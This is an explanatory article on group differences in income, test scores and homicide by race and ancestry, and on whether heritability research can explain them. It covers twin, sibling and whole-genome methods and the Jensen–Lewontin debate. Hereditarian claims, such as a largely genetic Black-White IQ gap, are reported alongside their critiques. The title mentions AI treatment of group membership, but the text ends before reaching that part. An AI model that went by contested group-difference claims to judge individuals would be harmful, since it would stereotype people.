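# Genetic and cultural explanations of group differences, and how AI systems should treat group membership

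## Which differences are in dispute, and what could cause them?

Populations distinguished by race, ancestry, sex or national origin differ on average in income, test scores, health and crime. Researchers have argued about why for more than a century. Some hold that genes account for part of the differences, while others point to culture, discrimination or the conditions in which people grow up. The argument matters in practice because employers, lenders, courts and hospitals make decisions about individuals, increasingly with AI systems that learn from records in which these differences appear. How large a difference is, what causes it and how people may use it are separate questions, and much of the public dispute comes from confusing them.

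A *gap* is the difference between two groups' averages on some outcome. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely individuals vary around an average, so that they can compare gaps measured on different scales. On most IQ tests, one SD is 15 points.

### Income, schooling and homicide

The United States has the longest and most detailed records. Its median household income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The table shows median household income by race, from Contreras's *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (2026), beside average mathematics scores from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Average scores of students in grades 4, 8, and 12* (2026). The scores are from the 2024 National Assessment of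 Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam given to national samples of pupils.

| Group | Median household income, 2025 | Grade 4 mathematics | Grade 8 mathematics | Grade 12 mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $126,300 | 259 | 308 | 177 |
| White | $91,930 | 247 | 286 | 157 |
| Hispanic | $73,260 | 227 | 258 | 133 |
| Black | $59,980 | 220 | 252 | 125 |

On these figures, the median Black household's income is about 65% of the median white household's. But the white figure appears to include white Hispanics, whom the more usual comparison leaves out. Against non-Hispanic white households, the ratio was 65.2% in 2022, 63.4% in 2023 and 60.5% in 2024, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Racial Gap in Median Income in the United States Is Expanding* (2025). The 65% for 2025 therefore doesn't show a recovery to the 2022 level, although Black household income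 did rise faster than white household income in 2025, by 4.8% against 3%. Household medians are a rough guide to what individuals earn, because they also depend on the number and age of earners in each household.

*Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 57 million children to compare income mobility among Americans born between 1978 and 1992. Among those who grew up with low-income parents, the white-Black gap in average income at age 27 fell from $12,994 to $9,521. Black adults from poor families earned about $1,400 more than the earlier cohort had, while white adults from poor families earned about $2,000 less, so more than half of the narrowing came from lower incomes among the white adults. A Black child's chance of rising from the bottom fifth of incomes to the top fifth did not change. Over the same years, the gap between white children of high-income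 and low-income parents grew from $10,383 to $13,202, making it larger than the gap between poor white and poor Black children.

In grade 8 mathematics the white-Black gap is 34 points. Individual scores at that grade spread with an SD of roughly 40 points, so the gap comes to about 0.85 SD, and the Asian lead over white pupils to a little over half an SD. (Grade 12 has a different scale, so the raw points there do not compare with the earlier grades.)

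The Black-White gap in test scores seems to have narrowed mostly in the early decades, which would reconcile two accounts that appear to conflict. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported on an analysis of more than seven million tests from 1971 to 2017 in which the gap shrank by about half. Education Next's *For nearly 50 years student achievement gap fails to close* describes a gap that narrowed in the early decades and then stayed flat for a quarter of a century. The long-run NAEP charts that The Hechinger Report compiled also show Black pupils gaining quickly on white pupils in the 1970s and 1980s. Black pupils kept improving afterwards, but the gap widened because white scores often rose faster.

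Homicide shows the widest gap. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 21.3 per 100,000 Black Americans and 3.2 per 100,000 white Americans were homicide victims in 2023. Its estimates of offending for 1980 to 2008 show a similar gap, at 34.4 per 100,000 for Black Americans and 4.5 for white Americans, though they rest on cases in which police identified a suspect. Such figures are most reliable for homicide, because arrests for lesser offences depend much more on where police look. The Black victimisation rate fell from 39.4 per 100,000 in 1991 to 19.6 in 2008, far too fast for genetic change to explain, but it was still about six times the white rate.

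Gaps in other countries do not always follow the American pattern. In England's examinations at age 16, pupils of Chinese and Indian descent score well above white British pupils. Black African pupils have caught up with or passed white British pupils, while Black Caribbean pupils score below them. A single "Black" category would hide the difference between Black African and Black Caribbean pupils.

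### Has the IQ gap narrowed?

The size of the Black-White gap on IQ tests has drawn more argument than any other figure, because both sides thought its history could show what caused it. J. Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen, the best-known defenders of a genetic explanation, argued in 2005 that the gap had been about 1.1 standard deviations for nearly a century. If so, changes in Black Americans' schooling, income and legal status over that period had left it untouched, which would be hard to explain if the environment were the cause.

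Dickens and Flynn tested the claim in *Black Americans Reduce the Racial IQ Gap* (2006). Publishers give each new edition of an IQ test to a sample meant to match the national population, and they collected nine such samples for four tests: the Wechsler tests for children and for adults, the Stanford-Binet, and the US military's qualification test. Dickens and Flynn set the white average at 100 and the white SD at 15, excluded Hispanics from the white group, and measured how the Black average changed between editions. For people under 25, it rose by 0.184 points a year, or 5.5 points from 1972 to 2002, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

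Dickens and Flynn also found that the gap widened with age in both years. In 2002, the projected Black average IQ was 95.5 at age 4 and 84.5 at age 23. The gain between the two years was about the same at every age, and nearly as large on *g*, the general factor that scores on different mental tests have in common, as on IQ as a whole. They checked whether intermarriage or changes in who identifies as Black could explain the gain, found that these could account for well under one point, and concluded that the environment was responsible.

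Rushton and Jensen replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Totality of Available Evidence Shows the Race IQ Gap Still Remains* (2006). They objected that Dickens and Flynn had picked the tests with larger gains, and named four that the main analysis left out. One showed a Black gain of 2.4 points, another a gain of at most 1.83, a third a loss of one point, and the last an ordinary gap of 1.05 SD in 2001. They added that standardisation samples seldom reach the poorest inner-city schools, and that the 5.5 points came from projecting a yearly rate over more years than most of the tests covered. A simple average of the earlier and later scores gave a gain of only 3.44 points, and they estimated the gain at between 0 and 3.44.

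The complaint about selection has some merit. Dickens and Flynn had reasons for dropping each test, but the dropped tests all pointed in the same direction. The figure of 3.44 is a raw average of gains on four tests, three of which span only 16 or 17 years, so it must understate the thirty-year change if the rise was at all steady. The Wechsler test for children, the only one that covers the whole period, shows a gain of 5.67 points. Most of that gain came after 1989, however, so the timing of the rise remains uncertain.

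Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* and a critic of environmental explanations, later analyzed results from another test, the Woodcock-Johnson, by year of birth. He found that the gap shrank by about half an SD between people born in the 1920s and those born around 1970, then grew slightly among people born later. So the gap did narrow, though it is uncertain when, and the narrowing may have stopped. In the sample for the 2014 edition of the Wechsler test for children, the gap was still about 12 points, or 0.8 SD. It is also unclear whether such tests measure the same thing in both groups.

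Comparisons between continents rest on much poorer data. Rushton and Jensen gave average IQs of 106 for East Asians and 70 for sub-Saharan Africans. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies using explicit rules for which samples to include, and found an average of about 82.

### What a gap means for individuals

Suppose two groups' test scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages differ by exactly one SD. About 16% of the lower-scoring group will score above the higher-scoring group's average, because that is the share of a bell curve that lies more than one SD above its own average. This rule fits real data fairly well. In the First World War draft results that Rushton and Jensen cite, the averages were 83 and 100, a gap of 1.13 SD, and 13% of Black draftees scored above the white average.

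In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group scores higher about 24% of the time. If the groups are the same size, the gap between their averages accounts for 20% of the variation in scores, and differences between members of the same group account for the other 80%.

A gap between group averages has a larger effect on the ratio between groups at the extremes, both high and low. If the averages differ by one SD, 2.3% of the higher group and 0.13% of the other pass a cut-off two SDs above the higher group's average, a ratio of about 17 to 1. A gap that is a poor guide to most individuals can therefore determine the make-up of a very selective programme. This is one reason people who look only at elite occupations and people who look only at ordinary workplaces form different impressions of the same gap.

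### What could produce a gap

Several kinds of cause could be at work. Groups might differ in how common certain *genetic* variants are, and those variants might affect the outcome. They might also differ in *culture*, such as the language spoken at home or the hours that families expect children to spend on homework. *Material conditions* such as family wealth, nutrition, pollution and the quality of local schools vary between groups too. *Discrimination* can affect people today, as when an employer rejects an application because of the applicant's name. Past discrimination can also have lasting effects, as when a family has no house to pass on because lenders refused the grandparents a mortgage.

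*Selective migration* is a cause that is easier to overlook. People who migrate are seldom typical of the country they leave. Roughly three-quarters of Indian American adults hold a bachelor's degree, which is several times the share in India. This is in large part because US visa rules favour skilled workers and students. Indian Americans' high incomes are therefore poor evidence about the genes or culture of Indians in general. Finally, part of a gap can come from *faulty measurement*. For example, some test questions may be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, or a survey may miss the poorest members of one group.

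"Genetic or cultural?" is a bad question to ask about this list, partly because it leaves out other causes. A child who swallows dust from lead paint and does worse at school as a result has been harmed by neither genes nor culture. Both answers can also be right, since a gap can have several causes at once. These causes can even work in opposite directions, so a gap of zero would not prove that no cause was operating.

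Genetic and social causes can also act through each other. Genes influence skin colour, so if employers turn away dark-skinned applicants, genes contribute to lower pay, though a change in the employers' behaviour would end that effect. Culture also affects genes. In populations that kept cattle for thousands of years, natural selection spread variants that let adults digest milk. The mix of causes may differ between outcomes and between groups, so a finding about test scores does not carry over to homicide, nor does a finding about Black and white Americans carry over to English pupils of Chinese and Caribbean descent.

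### Race and genetic ancestry

Any genetic explanation requires groups that differ genetically, but the statistics above mostly sort people by the race they report, not by genetic ancestry. Genetic ancestry means the populations from which a person's DNA descends, as geneticists estimate them from the DNA. How closely it corresponds to reported race has been disputed since 1972, when the geneticist Richard Lewontin published *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*. Lewontin studied 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, and found that about 85% of the variation in them was between individuals within the same population, 8% between populations of the same race, and only 6% between races. He concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance.

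In 2003 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards accepted Lewontin's numbers but rejected his conclusion, in a paper subtitled *Lewontin's fallacy*. Lewontin had treated each gene separately, and Edwards showed that genes taken together reveal much more about which population a person comes from. Suppose 30% of one population and 70% of another carry a certain variant. About 84% of the variation in it is then within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure, and a guess at a person's population from that variant alone will be wrong 30% of the time. With 20 such independent variants the error falls to about 3%, and with 100 it is nearly zero.

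Later work on real DNA supported Edwards on this point. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues analysed 377 genetic markers in 1,056 people from 52 populations, using a program that had no information about where anyone came from. It sorted them into clusters, five of which matched major geographic regions, even though 93 to 95% of the genetic variation lay within populations. Critics replied that the clusters partly reflected gaps between the places sampled, since gene frequencies mostly change gradually with geography. In the United States, where many people's ancestors came from distant parts of the world, genetic clusters closely match the race or ethnicity people report. Hua Tang and colleagues compared the two for 3,636 people in 2005 and found only five mismatches.

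Clusters and labels can match well and still differ. Katarzyna Bryc and colleagues estimated in 2015, from customers of the testing company 23andMe, that self-described African Americans had on average 73% African and 24% European ancestry, though this varied widely from person to person. Many of them would count as mixed in Brazil but are considered Black by American convention. "Hispanic" refers to a family's origin in a Spanish-speaking country and covers people of largely European, Native American or African descent. Lewontin's point about variation also still holds. In 2007 David Witherspoon and colleagues found that two people from the same population were genetically less alike than two people from different populations almost a third of the time when compared on 10 markers, and about 10% of the time on 1,000. The rate fell to practically zero only with many thousands of markers and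 populations that live far apart.

Neither side of this exchange settles anything about test scores or crime. Many small differences in variant frequency, in any direction and anywhere in the genome, are enough to sort people by ancestry. But for groups to differ genetically in a trait, the variants that raise it must be, on balance, more common in one group.

### Where researchers stand

*Hereditarians* hold that genes explain part of the average difference in test scores between racial groups. Rushton and Jensen took an extreme hereditarian position, attributing about 80% of the Black-White gap in the United States to genes. They cited ten lines of evidence, including brain size, adoption across racial lines and mixed ancestry. *Environmentalists*, including Dickens and Flynn, hold that non-genetic causes explain the difference. A third view is that present data are insufficient to determine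 how much each cause contributes. In 1996, a task force of the American Psychological Association found little direct evidence for a genetic explanation, found the proposed environmental explanations inadequate too, and said that nobody knew what caused the difference.

Professional bodies in genetics have mostly addressed the misuse of their field. In *Denouncing the Misuse of Genetics*, the American Society of Human Genetics calls any attempt to rank populations by genetics a fundamental misunderstanding of the subject. Four scientists make a related point in *On Race, Genetics, and Pseudoscience*, published by Violent Metaphors, saying that patterns of human genetic variation do not support a biological division of people into races. Both statements address racial classification and claims of superiority, so a hereditarian could accept much of them and still say that some gap between groups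 is partly genetic. The Institute for Behavioral Genetics (2023), at the University of Colorado, comes closer to the question of cause, warning that strong genetic influence on a trait within a group does not mean that differences between groups have anything to do with genes. This warning counters a common inference but does not settle what causes the differences.

Surveys of experts show more disagreement, and the results depend heavily on who answered. In 1984, Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman sent questionnaires to 1,020 scholars, mostly in psychology and education, and 661 (65%) replied. Of these, 45% attributed the Black-White IQ gap to both genetic and environmental causes, 15% to environment alone and 1% to genes alone. Another 24% thought the data insufficient, and the rest gave no answer.

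Heiner Rindermann and colleagues repeated the survey in 2013 and 2014. Their respondents attributed, on average, about half of the gap to genes. But only around a fifth of the people they invited took part, and no more than 102 answered any one question, so the result reflects the views of a small group of intelligence researchers more than those of scientists in general. Geneticists seem to lean the other way. The science magazine Undark (2025) reported that they are generally skeptical of attempts to show a genetic basis for such differences, even as hereditarians reuse data from their studies.

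Fear of speaking may distort the counts as well. Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 American psychology professors and published the results in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. Of the controversial hypotheses on their list, the professors were most inclined to discourage research on a genetic contribution to racial differences in test scores. Those who thought that hypothesis true were also the most reluctant to say so. This gives reason to suspect that open statements undercount hereditarians, but the size of the undercount is unknown because only about a tenth of the professors approached responded.

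## What does heritability measure, and how high is it for test scores and schooling?

Hereditarians usually begin with the fact that test scores run in families, partly because of genes. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. By itself, it does not explain a gap between two groups.

Heritability is the genetic variance in a trait divided by the total variance, where variance is the square of the SD. On an IQ scale with an SD of 15, the total variance is 225. If genetic differences account for 112.5 of that, heritability is 0.5, or 50%. Most studies estimate *narrow-sense* heritability, which counts only the effects of genetic variants that add up and leaves out interactions between variants.

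Because heritability is a ratio, a change in the environment can alter it. Suppose a government improved the worst homes and schools until the environmental variance fell by half, from 112.5 to 56.25. Heritability would rise to 67%, even though nobody's genes had changed. Something like this may have happened in Norway. In 1985 Andrew Heath and colleagues reported that genetic differences accounted for about 41% of the variation in schooling among Norwegian twins born before 1940. The figure was around 70% among men born later, who grew up as the country widened access to education, but it hardly changed among women.

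A highly heritable trait can still change. Height is among the most heritable human traits, yet South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 cm taller on average than those born in 1896. Heritability also doesn't apply to individuals. It makes no sense to say that half of somebody's IQ of 120 comes from their genes, since without an environment there would be no score to divide. Genes can be important to a trait even when its heritability is low. They are the reason people have two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because most of the variation comes from accidents and surgery.

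### Red hair and reading

In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks asked readers to imagine a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. The genetic variants that cause red hair would then also lower reading scores. Identical twins would both learn to read or both fail to, while fraternal twins would sometimes differ, so a twin study would find that reading was heritable. As with the employers who turn away dark-skinned applicants, the variants would cause the outcome, but only through how others treat the people who carry them.

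Comparing siblings doesn't avoid this problem, because the red-haired sibling would be the one who can't read. Milder versions probably occur everywhere. A teacher may encourage a child who is good-looking or placid, and a child who finds reading easy may get more books. These effects all count as genetic in heritability estimates, so even an accurate estimate is a poor guide to what changing schools or other people's behaviour could achieve.

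### The twin method

Identical twins share practically all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the two kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, the extra resemblance between identical twins must come from the extra half. Doubling it gives Falconer's formula, named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

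Suppose years of schooling correlate at 0.74 between identical twins and 0.525 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference of 0.215 gives a heritability of 0.43. The rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.31, is attributed to the environment that twins share, such as their parents' income. The remaining 0.26 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors in the data. These correlations are chosen to match the estimates of 0.43 and 0.31 in *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* (2020), which pooled 193,518 twins from 16 countries. For IQ, heritability depends on age. Claire Haworth and colleagues studied 11,000 pairs of twins and found that it rose from 41% at age 9 to 66% at age 17.

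Twin estimates of heritability depend on the *equal-environments assumption* that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Identical twins spend more time together and more often share friends. If that raised their correlation by only 0.05, the formula would double the error and overstate heritability by 0.10. Defenders of the method reply that people may treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, in which case the similar treatment still originates in their genes. They also cite studies of twins whose parents were mistaken about whether they were identical or fraternal, in which the twins' resemblance mostly follows their true type.

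There is also an error in the opposite direction. People tend to have children with partners of similar education, which geneticists call *assortative mating*. Fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant variants, so the formula gives too little to genes and too much to the shared environment. Kemper, Yengo and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs*, adjusted published twin results for this and put the heritability of schooling at 0.49, with a standard error of 0.08. (A standard error measures the uncertainty that comes from sampling, and the true value should usually lie within two of them.)

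### Measuring relatedness from DNA

The twin method uses theoretical values for the genetic similarity of relatives, while newer methods measure it from DNA. These newer methods differ mainly in which people they compare.

*Whole-genome estimates* use unrelated people. Some pairs share slightly more DNA than others, and researchers test whether those pairs also have more similar scores. Because the people in each pair did not share a home, the method does not need the equal-environments assumption, but other confounders remain. People from the same district tend to share both ancestry and schools, a form of *population stratification*. A variant that parents pass on may also have affected the parents themselves, for example by leading them to stay in education longer and then buy more books. Geneticists call the influence of relatives' variants an *indirect genetic effect*, and the influence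 of a person's own variants a *direct genetic effect*. The effect of red hair in Jencks's example counts as direct. Researchers can adjust for ancestry and birthplace, but *How to estimate heritability*, a guide for epidemiologists, lists the inability to account for environmental confounding as a limitation of genomic methods that use unrelated people.

*Sibling regression* avoids this problem by using random variation in how much DNA full siblings share. The average is half, but some pairs share 40% and others 60%. *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* puts the SD at about 4 percentage points. Researchers measure the share for each pair and test whether pairs that share more are also more alike in the trait. Because the variation is random, it is unrelated to the family's income, district or ancestry. The method therefore removes stratification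 and the effects of parents, but not siblings' influence on each other. However, it is very imprecise. If heritability were 0.4, the correlation between siblings who share 54% of their DNA would be only 0.032 higher than between siblings who share 46%, and detecting that difference takes many tens of thousands of pairs.

Relatedness disequilibrium regression extends the idea to people from different families. Young, Frigge and colleagues describe the method in *Relatedness disequilibrium regression estimates heritability without environmental bias*. How closely two people's parents are related predicts how closely the two people themselves are related, but chance makes their actual relatedness a little higher or lower. The method tests whether pairs who are more closely related than predicted are also more similar in the trait. Most of the pairs did not grow up together, so siblings' influence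 on each other matters much less. The method requires DNA from both parents of everyone in the sample.

### The whole-genome results

For nearly two decades, heritability estimates from DNA were well below those from twin studies, a gap known as *missing heritability*. One explanation was that DNA studies did not capture rare variants. The other was that twin studies counted some environmental effects as genetic.

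*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; published online in November 2025) is the largest test of the first explanation. The team analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and included variants found on as few as one in 10,000 chromosomes. Across 34 traits, these variants accounted on average for 88% of the heritability that the team estimated from relatives in the same biobank. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points of that, and rare variants for 20.

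The 88% is a share of the heritability estimated from relatives, who also share environments to some extent. The comparison does not involve twin studies. For fluid intelligence, which the biobank measures with a short reasoning test, the whole-genome estimate was 0.328 (standard error 0.027), compared with 0.405 from relatives. For education, it was 0.347 (standard error 0.009), compared with 0.409.

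The estimates for these two traits were also the most sensitive to geography. Wainschtein and colleagues found that fine-scale geographical structure in the United Kingdom had significantly inflated the uncorrected estimates, and that the usual adjustment for genetic ancestry did not fully account for it. They show the size of each drop only in a chart, from which the geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, reads the two estimates as 48–61% before adjustment and 40–43% after adjustment for ancestry. Grouping people by birthplace lowered them to 38–40%, and using finer groups lowered them to the final figures of about a third. The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height.

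Nobody knows whether a finer map would lower the figures again. The adjustment may also remove too much. If people with certain variants move to particular cities and have children there, birthplace carries some real genetic information. Rare variants add to the uncertainty because they account for about 43% of the estimate for education, the largest share for any trait in the study. They are often recent and local, so their effects are especially hard to separate from those of the places where their carriers grow up.

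### What changes within families

*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard, Morris and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of the usual genetic signal remains when siblings are compared with each other. The study used a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which searches the genome for variants associated with a trait, on about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies. It analyzed each variant twice, once across the whole population and once comparing each person with the average for their sibling group. If one sibling carries two copies of a variant and the other carries one, the first is half a copy above their average and the second is half a copy below, and the sibling analysis uses only those differences.

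The associations with education were 47% smaller within families (95% confidence interval 41 to 52%), those with cognitive ability were 22% smaller (6 to 37%), and those with height were 10% smaller. Heritability depends on the square of the effects, so it falls further. Heritability due to common variants dropped from 0.13 to 0.04 for education and from 0.24 to 0.14 for cognitive ability.

Some of the shrinkage comes from assortative mating rather than the environment, because assortative mating also inflates associations in the whole population. It seems to explain the result for height, but it doesn't seem to be enough for education, where parents probably matter a good deal. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the indirect effects of parents on education were about half the size of the direct effects. It estimates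 a much smaller effect for a sibling, about a tenth of the total association. But Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, warn that sibling comparisons generally fail to recover the direct effect when relatives influence one another.

Sibling regression, which covers all genetic variants, not only common ones, gives a lower but very uncertain figure for education. Kemper and colleagues obtained 0.14 in UK Biobank, and pooling this with Young and colleagues' estimate of 0.40 gave them 0.28. Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) assembled about 80,000 sibling pairs in *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes*, and Gusev gives their estimate for education as 0.076. The table lists these with results from other designs, including a Norwegian model of twins, siblings and their children in *Understanding indirect assortative mating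 and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment*.

| Method | Source | Heritability of education | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* | 0.43 | about 0.01 |
| Extended families, Norway | *Understanding indirect assortative mating* | 0.41 | about 0.03 |
| Relatives, UK Biobank | Wainschtein and colleagues | 0.409 | 0.015 |
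| Whole genomes of unrelated people | Wainschtein and colleagues | 0.347 | 0.009 |
| Sibling regression, UK Biobank | Kemper and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sibling regression, pooled | Kemper and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sibling regression, about 80,000 pairs | Markel and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Relatedness disequilibrium regression, Iceland | Young and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.09 |

A standard error measures only sampling error, and the estimates with small standard errors come from the methods most open to confounding. The pooled sibling estimate is compatible with values from 0.06 to 0.50, including the twin estimate. The result from 80,000 pairs is harder to reconcile with the twin estimate, because two standard errors above it is still only 0.27. But in the same project, Markel and colleagues also found sizeable genetic influences on cognitive performance, while their robust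 finding for education was that the family environment had an influence. So a low estimate for schooling does not carry over to IQ. This matters because so much of the research concerns schooling, which biobanks can record with a single question.

### Do twin studies exaggerate?

Gusev thinks the missing-heritability question is mostly settled and that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. Relatedness disequilibrium regression in Iceland, sibling regression on 23andMe customers and whole-genome data from UK Biobank each gave an average heritability of about 30%, while twin studies of similar traits average 50 to 60%. Rare variants can't explain the gap, since sibling regression already includes their effects.

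The averages from the three datasets agree impressively, but they cover different lists of traits, most of them physical. The twin estimates come from still other samples. For body mass index, sibling regression gives 39 to 55%, well above the other two methods, and Gusev himself suspects interactions there. The twofold claim also fits education only with the within-family estimates, because the whole-genome estimate of 0.347 is not far below the twin estimate of 0.43.

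Some of these objections are weaker when every method is applied to the same population. *The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway* (Ebeltoft, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to Norwegians aged 35 to 45, using official registers for education, occupation, income and wealth. A family-based model gave an average heritability of 32%, while a method using common genetic variants in unrelated people gave 15%. Differences between samples and errors in people's recall can't explain that gap, but the second method leaves out rare variants, which may explain part of it. The family-based estimates also depended on the model's assumptions. The estimate for wealth fell from 56% to 25% when the model allowed cousins to have similar environments.

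Hereditarians argue more convincingly that UK Biobank measured IQ badly. Its fluid intelligence test has 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Donald Lyall and colleagues reported in 2016 that scores correlated at only about 0.65 when people retook it some years later. Random error counts as non-genetic variation, so a noisy test lowers the heritability estimate. Correcting for this by dividing the estimate of 0.328 by 0.65 gives about 0.50, which is much closer to what twin studies find with longer tests.

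The correction is reasonable, but it scales up any confounding along with the genetic signal. If the corrected figure shrank within families as much as Howe and colleagues' estimate for cognitive ability did, it would be about 0.28. That is probably too low, because the adjustment for geography has already removed some of the same confounding. The reply is weaker for education. Correcting for the repeatability of 0.78 that Ebeltoft and colleagues cite for the biobank's measure would raise 0.347 to about 0.44, but twin studies of schooling also contain reporting errors and would need their own correction.

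The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the dispute in *Missing Heritability*, before the whole-genome results appeared in *Nature*, and concluded that nothing was settled. The size of IQ's heritability still seems unsettled, but there seems little doubt that it is above zero, because part of the genetic signal remains in comparisons between siblings. For schooling, the evidence now favours a direct genetic contribution smaller than twin studies suggest. A large within-family study using a full-length IQ test would help most. The 23andMe study had a large enough sample for a precise sibling regression, but it did not cover cognitive or behavioural traits, apparently because of restrictions on the data.

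## Can heritability within groups explain a difference between groups?

In 1969 Arthur Jensen argued that the high heritability of IQ made a genetic explanation of the Black-White gap likely. He put the conclusion cautiously. Dissent's *Race and IQ* quotes him as calling it "a not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes are strongly implicated in the gap. His reasoning starts from four premises:

1. IQ tests measure the same ability in Black and white Americans.
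2. Genes account for most of the variation in that ability among white Americans, and probably among Black Americans too.
3. The two groups' averages differ by about 15 points.
4. The environmental differences that researchers can identify are too small to produce such a gap, and educational programmes meant to close it have largely failed.

Jensen inferred that genes probably cause part of the gap. His premises don't prove this, and he didn't claim they did. In a 1970 passage quoted by Block (1995) in *How heritability misleads about race*, he claimed only that if two populations differ on average in a trait, they are more likely to differ genetically the more heritable the trait is within each. Rushton and Jensen, in *Thirty Years of Research on Race Differences in Cognitive Ability*, likewise grant that the causes of differences within groups don't necessarily imply anything about differences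 between them. They hold only that a cause known to work within groups is a reasonable candidate for the gap as well.

### Lewontin's corn

Richard Lewontin replied to Jensen in 1970 with a thought experiment. A gardener takes two handfuls of seed from one bag of genetically mixed corn and plants one in a plot with a good nutrient solution and the other in a plot with a poor one. The plots are otherwise identical. All the plants within a plot have the same environment, so genes account for all the variation in height there, and heritability is 100%. But the two handfuls do not differ genetically on average, so the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the nutrients. In a letter printed in *Herrnstein's Tricks* in The Harvard Crimson, Lewontin wrote that even if the heritability of IQ among white Americans were 100%, it would make no difference to the question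 of race.

The corn example shows that high heritability within groups doesn't prove that a difference between them is genetic. It is a weaker objection to Jensen's claim that high heritability makes a genetic difference more likely, because real populations don't grow in two uniform solutions. Block, a philosopher, challenges that claim with a different example. Women are shorter than men, and part of the variation in height within each sex is environmental. By Jensen's reasoning, women have probably had worse nutrition than men. We know that guess is wrong only because we know something about the nutrition of both sexes. Heritability might support a guess about two groups if nothing else were known about them, but a good deal is known about how Black and white Americans have lived.

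### The formula for between-group heritability

The behaviour geneticist John DeFries thought that Lewontin had picked an extreme case. In 1972 he published a formula that seems to connect heritability within groups to *between-group heritability*, a ratio meant to express how far a gap between averages is genetic:

between-group heritability ≈ within-group heritability × r(1 − t) / t(1 − r)

Here *t* is the share of all variation in the trait that lies between the groups, and *r* is the share of all its genetic variation that lies between them. Test scores are enough to find *t*, which is 0.2 for two groups of equal size whose averages are one SD apart. If heritability within groups is 0.75, the formula reduces to 3r / (1 − r), which gives 0 if *r* is 0, 0.33 if *r* is 0.1, 0.75 if *r* is 0.2, and 1 if *r* is 0.25.

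So the result depends on *r*, but finding *r* requires knowing how far apart the groups' genetic averages are, which is what the formula was supposed to determine. Jay Lush, who devised between-group heritability in the 1940s, worked with farm animals. Breeders can raise animals from different families in the same conditions and see what difference remains, but nobody can do this with human populations. DeFries acknowledged the problem and could only show what the ratio would be for various values of *r*.

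The within-group heritability in the formula is also less informative than it looks. Suppose it rises because genetic variation within each group grows, while the difference between the groups' genetic averages stays the same. A smaller share of all genetic variation then lies between the groups, so *r* falls by exactly enough to cancel the change. Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, show that for two groups the ratio simplifies to an expression with no within-group term:

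between-group heritability = (genetic difference)² / (genetic difference + environmental difference)²

The sum in the denominator is the gap itself. The table applies this to a group that scores one SD below another.

| Genetic difference (SD) | Environmental difference (SD) | Between-group heritability | Gap if environments were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | none |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | group scores 0.5 SD lower |
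| +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | group scores 0.5 SD higher |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.64 | group scores 0.8 SD lower |
| +1.5 | −2.5 | 2.25 | group scores 1.5 SD higher |

Squaring removes the sign of the genetic difference, so a ratio of 0.25 fits a group with a genetic disadvantage of half an SD or one with a genetic advantage of half an SD hidden by much worse conditions. Squaring also means that the ratio isn't the percentage of the gap that is genetic, since a gap that is half genetic gives 0.25, and that it can exceed 1. Schraiber and Edge note that evolutionary models might one day narrow the range of *r*, but the direction would still be unknown.

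Block had already argued that people who ask "how much" of the gap is genetic assume that the answer lies between none and all of it, which makes zero look like an extreme position. If the lower-scoring group could instead have a genetic advantage, zero lies in the middle of the range. Block doesn't think such an advantage is likely, and the example gives no reason to think so, but it shows that heritability can't rule one out.

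In *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, a comment that *PNAS* declined to publish, Fuerst and Warne reply that within-group heritability becomes informative if whatever makes groups differ also makes individuals within each group differ. They call this assumption common causation. It is reasonable to test, but it doesn't establish that a gap is genetic. Suppose lead exposure lowers scores in both groups, and the gap exists only because one group is exposed to more lead. Common causation holds, but the gap is entirely environmental. To infer a genetic cause, a hereditarian must also argue that the shared environmental causes could not differ enough between the groups to produce the gap.

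### How large would the environmental difference have to be?

This is a better argument than the one from heritability alone. If genes account for most of the variation among individuals, the ordinary range of environments makes little difference to scores, so only a very large difference in environments could produce a 15-point gap between groups.

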